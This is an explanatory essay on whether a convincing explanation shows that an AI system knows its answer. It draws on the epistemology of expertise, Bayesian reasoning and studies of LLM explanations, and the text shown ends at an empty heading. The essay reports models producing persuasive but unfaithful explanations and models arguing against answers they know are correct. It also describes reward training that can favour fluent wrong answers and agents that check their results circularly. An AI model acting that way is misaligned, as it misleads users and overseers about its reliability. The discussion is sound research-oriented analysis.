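# Does a Convincing Explanation Show That an AI System Knows Its Answer?

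## What it means to be convincing, to be correct and to know

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give an answer along with a derivation, a set of considerations or an account of how they approached the problem. People who cannot work out the answer themselves use this explanation to decide whether to believe it. People have long asked how far a human expert's convincing explanation supports the answer that comes with it, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists now ask the same about machines.

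Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists to test AI systems, includes a physics question about a projectile that explodes in flight. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, tried it four times and used the same textbook argument each time. The forces between the pieces of a shell cannot change the motion of its centre of mass, the average position of its matter, so that point stays on the path the unbroken shell would have followed. If a shell that would have landed 100 metres away breaks into equal halves and one half lands at 60 metres, the other must land at 140. Anyone with some school physics can follow this argument, and the principle is sound.

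The answer was wrong all four times. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that the fragments can land at different times, so their landing places do not describe the system at any single instant. Once the first half hits the ground, the ground pushes on it and the centre of mass leaves its old path. The argument works only with a further assumption, which the model did not make.

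### Four questions about one answer

A reader of such a derivation wants to know whether the answer is correct, whether the system knows it, and whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually led the system to its answer. The reader can also ask whether the explanation is convincing, and this is the only one of the four questions that the reader can settle by introspection. This report calls the reader a judge, meaning a person or another AI model that has to accept or reject an answer and cannot easily work it out alone. An explanation's persuasiveness is how much it raises the judge's belief in the answer, whether or not the answer is true.

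Knowing is the hardest of these notions to define. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five philosophical definitions and translates each into a test for language models. One definition excludes lucky guesses because they don't belong to a coherent set of beliefs, and another excludes them because they aren't justified. But even a justified belief can be true by luck. In a standard example, John mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because the field also contains a sheep he cannot see.

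Whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes and gave a correct step-by-step explanation, so it knows this under the definition that requires a justification. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so it does not know this under the definition that requires coherent beliefs. A model may also contradict itself when only the wording changes, for example by naming Berlin as the capital of Germany in one sentence and Hamburg in a paraphrase.

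Someone who wants to rely on an AI system needs a demanding sense of "know". In this sense, a system knows an answer if the answer is correct and the system holds it on grounds that make it reliably right, so that it remains correct under rewording, follow-up questions and use in new cases. One can test for this without deciding whether machines have beliefs in the way people do, which is disputed. In a 2024 survey by Fierro and colleagues, 54% of philosophers said that language models do not know things at present, and 11% said that they do. Among computer scientists, the figures were 31% and 34%.

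### How the four come apart

A model can guess the right answer and still give a convincing explanation for it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that a model assigned to each of four options in a multiple-choice question, took the most likely option, and only then prompted the model to explain why that option was the answer. For some questions, the chosen option had a probability below 0.4, compared with 0.25 for a random guess. Some of these answers will be right, and the model is prompted to explain them just as it is for answers with a higher probability. The paper illustrates the method with a made-up case in which the model gives option C a probability of 0.46 and a person who reads the explanation gives it 0.95. C is wrong in this case, but if it had been right, the reader would have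 been confident and correct even though the model knew no more.

There are many degrees between guessing and knowing. Anthropic (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro simplified particle-physics formulas that researchers had worked out by hand for small numbers of particles, spotted a pattern, and conjectured a formula for any number of particles. A separate run of GPT-5.2 then spent about twelve hours deriving the same formula and proving it. The conjecture was correct before it was proved, but the proof gave grounds for believing it.

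A model can also have relevant knowledge and still be marked wrong. Ansari and colleagues examined another question, whose answer is the sum of three numbers that arise in a quantum field theory calculation. In each of four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol found all three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals, which gave 35/384 instead of 192. A judge who looks only at the last line will conclude that the model had no idea how to solve the problem. On a different problem, about the tension in a rope, the model's answer was correct, but an automatic grader gave it no credit because the reference solution wrote the same quantity in another algebraic form.

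In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme version in three small models that are now well behind the frontier. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether a candidate answer was correct, and tested it on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who married whom or who wrote a book. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 tries. It is doubtful that this amounts to knowing in the demanding sense. The researchers used only one wording of each question, so they did not test whether the ranking would hold if the question were rephrased. But the model's internal activity did separate the true answer from the false ones, which a reader could not have seen from its output.

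A correct answer may come with invented reasons. One question that Steyvers and colleagues used describes a moving 1.5 kg cart that hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it, and asks what the two carts then have in common. The answer is velocity, because they are stuck together. GPT-3.5 chose velocity, but in one of the explanations it generated, the reason given was that collisions conserve velocity. Collisions conserve momentum, not velocity, and here the moving cart slows to three quarters of its original speed.

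An explanation can be correct and still have nothing to do with how the system got its answer. An experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows this. The researchers took answers from one model, DeepSeek R1, and had a different model, DeepSeek V3, write arguments for them. The participants, who were high-school graduates, said in 83% of cases that these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said the same in only 56.5% of cases about the text that DeepSeek R1 had actually written on its way to the answer. People's sense that an explanation shows how a system reached its answer is evidently a poor guide to whether it does.

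Finally, a system can argue against what it holds to be true. Palod and colleagues also prompted DeepSeek V3 to argue both for and against an answer. One problem was to evaluate an integral whose value is π²/4 − 2. The model derived that value correctly, then gave reasons to doubt it, including that a sign error would lead to the rival option, π²/4 + 2. A judge who saw only the second half would read an argument against the correct answer from a system that had just derived it. The model was told to argue this way, but Gekhman and colleagues note that models sometimes give a wrong answer without being told to, even though they know the right one.

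### The kinds of text a user may see

The same integral shows how much the explanations themselves differ:

∫ x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) dx, from −π/2 to π/2.

A bare answer is only the letter of the correct option, here "A". A reasoning trace is the text that the model writes while working towards its answer. DeepSeek R1's trace for this problem wanders. It begins with a partly remembered trick for integrals of this form and derives it. After the line "But wait: Is that property always valid?", it derives the trick again, carries out the integration and ends with uncertainty about how to format the letter A. A summary of the trace, which Palod and colleagues obtained from a third model, keeps the trick and the result but omits the doubts and replaces most of the integration with a remark that the necessary calculations give the stated value. A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer has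 been fixed. DeepSeek V3's is the neatest version. Since 1/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) add up to 1, the two halves of the range combine into the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2, which it evaluates by integrating by parts twice.

The trace comes before the answer and so may have influenced it, whereas a post-hoc explanation cannot have. Even so, the trace may not be a faithful record of how the system reached its answer. Users seldom get to choose which of the two they see. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries instead of the raw traces, so a person who opens the "thinking" panel of a commercial chatbot is probably not reading the trace itself.

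Developers also train models on human approval, which affects how all these texts read. Usually, people compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a separate program, the reward model, which scores responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model over many rounds so that its responses get higher scores. The scores favor correct responses only insofar as the people comparing them notice errors, so a wrong response that reads well may score as high as a right one if they miss its mistakes. Palod and colleagues suspect that this is why post-hoc explanations persuade so well, though their experiment did not test it.

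### How far a convincing explanation should move a judge

Suppose a judge has read an explanation and found it convincing. How much more likely is the answer to be correct? Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the chance that the answer is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and 90% is odds of 9. The prior odds are the odds before the judge reads the explanation. The likelihood ratio is how often explanations convince the judge when the answer is correct, divided by how often they do so when it is wrong.

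Suppose, for illustration, that explanations convince a judge 80% of the time when the answer is correct and 60% when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 1.33. With a prior of 50%, a convincing explanation raises the odds that the answer is correct from 1 to 1.33, a probability of 57%. Equivalently, out of 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, the judge accepts 80 and 60, so 80 of the 140 accepted answers are correct. The judge is convinced in most cases but learns very little. If explanations of wrong answers convinced only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 8 and the probability would rise from 50% to 89%.

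| Prior probability that the answer is correct | After a convincing explanation, rates 80% and 60% | After a convincing explanation, rates 80% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 33% | 75% |
| 50% | 57% | 89% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

The less favourable rates are plausible. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who read a post-hoc defence accepted 74% of correct answers and 58% of wrong ones.

In the bottom row the judge ends up with a well-founded belief either way, but with the 80% and 60% rates nearly all of the support comes from the prior. This is common with current models. After Ansari and colleagues removed or repaired faulty questions and corrected the grading, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was between 87% and 95% on five of their six sets of physics problems, and 79% on the sixth. A person who believes such a model about a well-posed textbook problem will usually be right, even without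 reading the derivation.

The top row covers a different kind of question. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents whole research projects that physicists had already carried out, and the best agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27.4% of its attempts. To pass, an agent needed correct numerical results and a paper that met the essential scientific requirements. The numerical results were correct in 45.8% of attempts, so many of them came with an inadequate paper. The prior therefore depends heavily on the question, and a judge who trusts an AI system on open research as much as on textbook problems will badly overestimate how often it is right.

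Like the prior, the likelihood ratio is not a fixed property of the system, because it also depends on the judge. A specialist in mechanics might have asked at once whether the two fragments land together. Features that make an explanation more convincing need not raise the ratio. You and colleagues report that physicists who reviewed the failed attempts of another agent, GPT-6 Astra, found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48% of them. One typical form was circular checking, in which the agent tests its result by a method that rests on the same wrong assumption. Reading that the result passed a check will reassure most readers, but a circular check cannot detect an error in the assumption it shares with the result.

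An explanation that fails to convince is also evidence. If a judge is convinced by 80% of explanations for correct answers and 60% of those for wrong ones, the judge is left unconvinced 20% of the time when the answer is correct and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Failing to convince this judge therefore halves the odds that the answer is correct, lowering a 50% prior to 33%. Convincing the judge is less informative, since it raises the same prior only to about 57%.

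### Discrimination and calibration

Judges usually have some degree of confidence in an answer rather than simply accepting or rejecting it, and two measures describe how good that confidence is. Discrimination is how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. To measure it, Steyvers and colleagues sort answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving bands with more answers more weight.

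A judge can be good at telling correct answers from wrong ones but badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose Anna and Ben each assess ten answers, five of them correct. Anna gives 99% to every correct answer and 91% to every wrong one. Her AUC is 1, but her average confidence is 95% when only half the answers are correct. Anyone who has seen her record can learn to correct for this by reading "91%" as "wrong". Ben gives 50% to every answer. His calibration is perfect, but his AUC is 0.5, and no adjustment would help separate correct answers from wrong ones because he gives them all the same number.

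For a judge who only says yes or no, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two acceptance rates. Rates of 80% and 60% give 0.60, and rates of 80% and 10% give 0.85. If a more assured style of writing raised the first pair to 95% and 75%, the judge would accept many more answers, but the AUC would still be 0.60.

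## How philosophers say a layperson can recognise an expert

A judge learns more from being convinced by an explanation if they can reliably tell good explanations from bad ones, but people who need help with a question are usually poor at that too. Philosophers have worried about this problem since antiquity. They had human doctors, witnesses and scientists in mind, and some of their advice relies on facts about people that are not true of AI systems.

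### From Plato to Hardwig

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he used to visit patients with his brother, a doctor, and talk them into surgery when his brother could not. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for a post as a doctor, the orator would win. Socrates replies that the orator would win only if the audience knew no medicine. Gorgias's patients did well to listen to him, but only because his brother had chosen the treatment, and Gorgias would have been just as persuasive about a useless one.

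Two other dialogues describe how to test a claim to knowledge by asking questions. In the *Apology*, Socrates questions people with a reputation for wisdom. The poets cannot explain their own poems, and he concludes that they compose by inspiration, not knowledge. The craftsmen know their crafts but wrongly think this makes them wise about other things. In the *Meno*, Socrates leads an uneducated slave boy to the solution of a geometry problem. He says the boy has only true opinions so far, which will become knowledge if someone asks him the same things many times and in many ways. This is close to the demanding sense of "know", in which an answer has to survive rewording and follow-up questions. But the test needs a questioner who notices when a reply is bad, and Socrates could do this because he already knew the geometry.

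The American philosopher John Hardwig, whose work shaped much of the modern discussion, argued in 1985 that even specialists depend on work they cannot check. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it. In 1991 he called this kind of trust blind. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) reads Hardwig as accepting that a layperson can gain knowledge from an expert, but leaving her without good reasons to trust that expert over another. Goldman asked whether she could have such reasons.

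### Goldman's novice and two experts

Goldman imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other, as a juror might in a trial. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none that she trusts enough to use, and she lacks the time or ability to become an expert before she has to decide. So she can't assess the two as scientists often assess one another, by checking how far a colleague's views agree with their own. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions, and a person may lack both even if everybody considers them an expert.

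A novice who starts with the experts' arguments can check some of the statements in them, called exoteric statements. Many others are esoteric, which means that only someone with the relevant expertise can tell whether they are true. The novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, especially when the other expert says that it doesn't.

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify belief. In direct argumentative justification, the listener gains good grounds for accepting the premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion. In indirect argumentative justification, the listener infers how much the speaker knows from how well the speaker argues. Suppose one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other never rebuts anything in return. A novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are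 sound, but the first expert's greater expertise may be the best explanation of the difference. If it is, the first expert's conclusion is more likely to be true.

The exploding shell example illustrates both kinds of reason. A reader who notices that the two fragments may land at different times has a direct reason to reject GPT-5.6 Sol's answer. A reader who knows no physics might instead watch a second speaker raise this objection and see that the first speaker has no reply. She doesn't know whether the objection is right, but she has an indirect reason to trust the second speaker more.

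Hardwig stressed that a novice lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion. Goldman answers that she may still have her own reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He claims only that this is possible, not that it is easy. He is especially wary of quick, smooth replies. They may show that a speaker has already thought about the objections, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that a confident manner is least trustworthy where people pay a high price for it, as in adversarial courts.

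### Evidence from outside the argument

The arguments are the first of five sources of evidence that Goldman considers. The others are agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts by people qualified to rate them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Agreement seems straightforward, since ten experts ought to count for more than one. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when they do. If two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio of their joint belief is the product of two ratios:

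[P(X believes it, if true) ÷ P(X believes it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

The first ratio measures what X's opinion is worth alone, and the second measures what Y's agreement adds. If Y blindly believes whatever X believes, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

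Suppose, for illustration, that X accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. X's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises a 50% prior to 67%. The effect of a second opinion depends on how Y reached it:

| Who agrees with X | Y agrees when X is right | Y agrees when X is wrong | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | – | – | 67% |
| A blind follower | 100% | 100% | 67% |
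| A colleague who notices some of X's mistakes | 90% | 75% | 71% |
| An equally good expert who worked independently | 80% | 40% | 80% |

A thousand blind followers would leave the probability at 67%. The novice therefore needs some reason to think Y would have spotted the error if X had been wrong, perhaps because Y ran a separate experiment or looked hard for flaws in X's reasoning. Goldman thinks scientists often check each other's work in these ways. But he points out that people in one field tend to learn from the same teachers, so a novice shouldn't assume their opinions are independent. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not tell a novice to side with them.

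Appraisals and credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because established experts certify people who have mastered the methods and accept the basic facts that those experts consider correct. If a field rests on a mistake, its experts will give degrees to people who have learned that mistake.

Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. So a novice can learn something useful just from knowing who paid for a study. This doesn't help much if both experts have interests at stake, though, and a bias that affects a whole discipline is very hard for an outsider to see.

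Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence. He argues that novices can use them even if they could not have judged an expert's earlier answers at the time, because a statement that only experts can check (an "esoteric" one) can later become one that anyone can check (an "exoteric" one). In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. Similarly, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can see that the car runs after the repair. Such successes are rarely luck, because the mechanic could have tried so many other things. Once novices have verified a few experts in this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. However, a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each witness has been right.

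### Does applying the criteria take expertise?

Goldman's critics doubt that a novice can apply these criteria when she most needs them. Levy (2024) makes this objection most fully in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, going through the criteria one by one. A well-prepared industry spokesman will out-argue a real scientist unless the scientist is also a skilled debater. Agreement among experts counts only if they are suitably independent, but scientists rightly rely on one another all the time. A biologist, for instance, may work within evolutionary theory without having tested it herself. How much reliance is too much varies by field, and only someone who knows the field can judge. Climate sceptics exploit this by calling the scientific consensus groupthink.

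The other sources have similar problems. Both sides of a public controversy usually have people with excellent credentials. Climate sceptics, for example, could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Each side can also accuse the other of being motivated by money, since many scientists depend on research grants. Even track records can be disputed. If a mechanic fits new brake pads and they work well, the customer knows the mechanic can fit brake pads but still can't tell whether the old ones needed replacing.

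Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement on a field outside her own. If a distinguished physicist is unreliable about epidemiology, someone with no scientific training is unlikely to do better at judging which epidemiologist has the stronger case. Levy says people do use Goldman's criteria, but only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor and someone who distrusts them will not, though both are applying the rule about credentials correctly. He prefers changing the environment, for example by making reliable news sources and real experts more prominent, to instructing the novice.

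Grundmann, in a handbook chapter also called *Experts*, shares many of these doubts but thinks laypeople can still identify experts. He rejects convincingness as a guide, partly because laypeople often don't know what to make of a specialised claim, and partly because they find many true theories absurd and many false ones plausible. He also thinks a layperson should defer to an expert instead of weighing the expert's reasons against her own. He gives debating skill no substantial weight either. A layperson can count how many objections a speaker answers, but a quack may answer just as many. Counting only the good answers would work better, but she would have to be an expert to recognise them.

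His own method has two steps. Laypeople should first look for people whom science has selected under good conditions, which include training, open competition, critical scrutiny and openness to different people and methods. They should then accept what most of these people agree on. The first step is needed because someone who doesn't know who the experts are can't follow the advice to believe what the experts agree on. A layperson should stop trusting these people if she learns that the conditions have failed, as they did when the Soviet state imposed Lysenko's false theories on biology.

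This only partly answers the sceptic. Grundmann's layperson starts by trusting science as an institution, and Levy would say that she is extending her trust, as everyone does. The advice works well for someone who trusts scientific institutions and has no reason to doubt them, but it gives someone who distrusts them little reason to change her mind. Both philosophers do agree that a layperson learns very little about a speaker's expertise from how well the speaker argues.

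Levy's case is strongest for long-running public controversies. Such a dispute would probably have ended already if a simple check of credentials or past predictions could settle it. He concedes that the criteria filter out much bad testimony elsewhere. For many questions that people ask an AI system, such as why a spreadsheet formula fails, no organised group is trying to obscure the evidence, and the user can often see whether the answer worked.

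### When an explanation feels clear

A novice who tries to follow an argument herself has to decide when she has understood it. Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, argues that people often decide this by feel. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people treat confusion as a signal to keep thinking and a sense of clarity as a signal to stop. This is usually sensible, but anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get people to stop investigating before they find the flaws.

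According to Nguyen, someone who understands a subject sees how its parts fit together, can quickly explain new cases, and can pass the explanation on to others. A false system of ideas can give its followers the same experiences. A conspiracy theory, for example, lets them easily sort people into friends and enemies and explain any event. Its inventor even has an advantage over an honest scientist, because he can choose the most satisfying version without having to fit the facts, and the theory only needs to hold up until its audience stops checking.

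Nguyen finds partial support in psychological research on fluency, the ease with which people process information. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a legible font. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued that relying on fluency is reasonable when most of the statements a person encounters are true, and that it works better as the share of true statements grows. Nguyen accepts this but adds that the habit is easy to exploit, particularly in areas with no obvious test of success. Engineers learn that their theory of bridges is wrong when the bridges fall down, but people with a mistaken theory of morality or society get no such obvious sign.

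The evidence on fonts and familiarity concerns small effects, and Nguyen presents his larger claim as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. If he is right, a clear explanation both raises a judge's confidence and makes her less likely to ask the follow-up question that would have exposed a mistake. Nguyen compares environments that are harmful by accident to a very good pastry shop, which is bad for a diet although the baker means no harm. A developer who trains a model to give explanations that people like could produce a similar result without wanting to mislead anyone.

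### People who can talk and people who can do

A person can learn to talk about a field as its specialists do without being able to do their work. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise. Collins had acquired it over decades of studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. In one test, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions about the field, and nine other gravitational-wave physicists compared the answers. Seven of the nine could not tell which set came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

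The judges in that test were specialists, and if they could not tell the physicist from the sociologist by the answers, a novice could not either. Collins was not a fraud, though. He could match the physicist's answers because he had learned a great deal of physics, and a layperson could safely have asked him questions of that kind. But it would have been dangerous to infer from his answers that he could build a detector.

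People can also know something without being able to explain it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and his best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve needed to stay upright depends on the angle of the fall and the square of the speed. Few cyclists could state this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. On Polanyi's view, Socrates was too quick to conclude that poets who could not explain their poems lacked knowledge.

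Grundmann's more intellectual example is the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who correctly solved many hard problems without having proofs. Grundmann counts him as an expert others should have deferred to, even though he could not have shown them why he was right. Someone who judged expertise by explanations would not have recognised him as an expert.

The likelihood ratio falls when fluent talkers convince a judge of wrong answers, and when inarticulate experts fail to convince her of correct ones. It can fall below 1. Suppose she is convinced by 60% of the wrong answers she hears and 50% of the correct ones. If she starts out thinking an answer is 50% likely to be correct, being convinced by it should lower that probability to about 45%, so she would do slightly better to distrust the answers that convince her.

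### Applying the five sources to AI systems

Bell (2026) observes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that users of AI systems face the novice's problem again when they have to choose among several chatbots. Someone who asks only one chatbot is in one respect worse off than Goldman's juror, who hears both sides. They usually get one explanation and no rebuttal, so they have no debate from which to infer who knows more.

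*Arguments.* A layperson can infer a person's expertise indirectly from their performance because a detailed and fluent defence of a position is hard to produce without long study, which took Collins decades. A language model can produce a fluent defence of either side with very little computation. DeepSeek V3 argued both for and against the correct value of an integral when Palod and colleagues prompted it to. The model's general training therefore explains its fluency much better than knowledge of the particular answer does. A judge could recreate Goldman's contest by having a second system attack the first one's answer, and researchers have tested whether this kind of AI debate helps.

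Direct justification may work better. A human expert has limited patience, but a chatbot will restate a step in simpler words as often as the user likes, define each term and suggest a way to check the result. The user may then be able to verify some premises that were esoteric at first. Landes (2025) argues in *Learning from AI's Bullshit* that what matters is whether a claim lies within the reader's own "epistemic reach". Once a user has run a piece of code or looked up a quotation, they no longer have to trust the chatbot about it. But repeated simplification also produces the feeling of clarity that Nguyen warns about, and if the model is wrong, the simpler version will be wrong too.

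*Agreement.* Several runs of one model resemble a guru's followers, whom Goldman describes as intellectual clones. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same mistake about the exploding shell every time, so a user who asked four times and treated the answers as independent evidence would have become much too confident. Repetition does help against errors that vary at random, such as an arithmetic slip that appears in only some runs. If the runs disagree, the user also learns that at least one of them is wrong.

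Models from different companies are more independent than copies of one model, but it is hard to know how much more. Their developers train them on much of the same public text, so they may have picked up the same misconceptions. Goldman's formula depends on whether the second model is less likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong than when it is right. Most users cannot tell, but a researcher could measure this by testing both models on questions with known answers.

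*Appraisals.* An AI system's closest equivalent to a degree is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Mistakes in the test can make these scores misleading, as with the faulty physics questions that Ansari and colleagues had to remove or repair. A good score may also mean less for an AI system than for a person. Examiners assume that a student who passes a physics exam has the other abilities that usually go with passing, and long experience with people supports that assumption. Specialists can make a better appraisal by reading a system's work, as physicists did with GPT-6 Astra's failed research attempts, but few users can pay for the time this takes.

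*Interests.* A language model's answers can reflect the interests of the companies behind it, though a user may think it impartial because it has no salary or reputation to protect. Its developer wants people to keep using it, and its training rewards answers that people approve of. A business that builds a service on the model can also give it instructions that the user never sees. A novice can at least ask who is paying a human expert, but most users cannot find out about a chatbot's training or its hidden instructions.

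An AI system's track record is easier to test than a human expert's, because researchers can ask the system thousands of questions with known answers, which no juror could do with an expert witness. Levy notes that even someone who has no idea how a language model works can see whether ChatGPT is working as designed or producing obvious nonsense. But this tests the work of the engineers who built it. The chatbot's answers can sound sensible and still be false, which is harder for the user to see.

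The larger difficulty is deciding which track record applies. A mechanic who has repaired many cars can probably repair the next one. AI systems' abilities are less even, and a good record on textbook physics is weak evidence of how well a system will do on a whole research project. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a user's good experience may have been with an earlier model. Cases in which people could later check a system's answers show how useful such records are in practice.

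### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

Philosophers also disagree about whether people should ever treat an AI system as they treat a trusted expert. According to Grundmann, treating someone as an epistemic authority on a subject means deferring to her judgement whatever one's own reasons for thinking otherwise, rather than counting her opinion as one piece of evidence among others. In 2025 the philosopher Rico Hauswald examined the arguments for and against granting AI systems this status and argued that the idea of artificial epistemic authorities is worth taking seriously.

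Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replied that language models deserve no such standing. One of his arguments relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", talk produced without regard for whether it is true. Another is that an authority must be able to take responsibility for what it says, and a language model cannot. Hauswald answered in the same journal, the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*. His title makes a fair point, since a source can be reliable without any regard for the truth. People reasonably believe a thermometer, for example, because it is usually right.

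The argument from responsibility is harder to dismiss. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. Taken strictly, this seems too strong. If a system had answered a certain kind of question correctly ten thousand times, we would have good grounds to believe its next answer, whether or not anyone accepted responsibility for it. But responsibility affects how reliable people are. A doctor who may lose her licence has a reason to check before she speaks and to say when she is unsure. Some of our trust in a confident expert depends on that pressure, and a chatbot's confident tone is not evidence of any similar pressure.

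Some philosophers have argued that laypeople cannot see into an expert's reasoning any more than into a neural network, so if blind trust is acceptable in one case it should be acceptable in the other. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, Opacity, and Trust in AI Systems*, denies that experts and neural networks are alike as objects of trust just because both are opaque. Goldman's work gives her conclusion some support. The novice he describes cannot follow the expert's reasoning, but she may know about the expert's training, rivals and past successes, so her trust need not be blind.

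Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison against Boisseau by arguing that it was meant to show only that an AI system can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems have expertise and attribute it instead to the combination of a system and a person who has made its abilities her own.

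Being an expert is different from being worth believing, as one of Grundmann's examples shows. Max can't do any advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew is a famous mathematician who instantly answers whatever Max asks. Max's answers are nearly always right, yet nobody would call him a mathematician. Someone who only wanted a correct answer could still ask Max, as long as Andrew was available. A language model that repeats a result from its training text is in a similar position, and it may fail on a question that nobody has answered before. The run of GPT-5.2 that proved the particle-physics formula was different, because it had no one to get the proof from.

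### Whether it matters who wrote an argument

One version of the dispute concerns philosophers' own work. In July 2026 the philosophy news site Daily Nous published *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, which presents an argument by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and often cannot assess every detail, so he argues that they also need evidence about the quality of the evidence in front of them. If an expert chose the words herself, that is some reason to think they are worth reading, even if a language model had produced exactly the same text.

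He does not think it is enough for the expert to read and approve a model's draft. Readers tend to accept a word that is nearly right, when writing the sentence themselves would have made them search for the right one. Experts may also respond to distinctions they could not state, as in Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge, so they may not notice when a draft has missed one.

In Bayesian terms, Schwitzgebel's argument concerns the prior more than the likelihood ratio. It is about how likely a text is to be good before anyone has read it closely, so it depends on how good human and AI authors currently are. He holds that "Human experts think differently and better than LLMs". That may be true in much of philosophy, but it can't be assumed for every subject. Matthew Braham, commenting on the post, asked whether an AI solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers,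 would not be worth reading.

Other readers questioned what journals should do about AI-written papers. Dale Miller suggested that when a leading journal publishes a paper, the reviewers' approval is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether the author is a human or an AI. A commenter called Grumpy Logician disagreed, because published papers vary widely in quality and the author has usually thought about the topic for longer than any reviewer. Eli Alshanetsky accepted Schwitzgebel's view of expert word choice but pointed out that nobody can verify who wrote a text. A rule against AI-written papers would have to rely on authors' promises and editors' hunches.

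Those hunches may be unreliable. Braham had informally tested whether colleagues could tell AI-written texts from human ones, and he reported success rates between 53% and 66%, where guessing would give about 50%. Another commenter scored 75% and objected that the texts were short hotel reviews, which are formulaic whoever writes them. A longer philosophical paper might be easier to recognise.

One reader said that, before AI, they had assumed a difficult passage by a human author would make sense to anyone who worked at it. When a passage by Claude was hard to follow, they could not tell whether the subject was difficult or the passage made no sense.

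## When theory says that being convinced is good evidence

Philosophers' advice to the novice depends heavily on facts about the speaker, such as her training and past successes. Computer scientists have studied a version of the problem in which the listener doesn't need to trust the speaker. A checker with little computing power must decide whether to believe a much more powerful prover that may be lying. The checker can sometimes become almost certain of a claim it could never have worked out itself, and mathematicians can prove when that certainty is justified.

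### Interactive proofs

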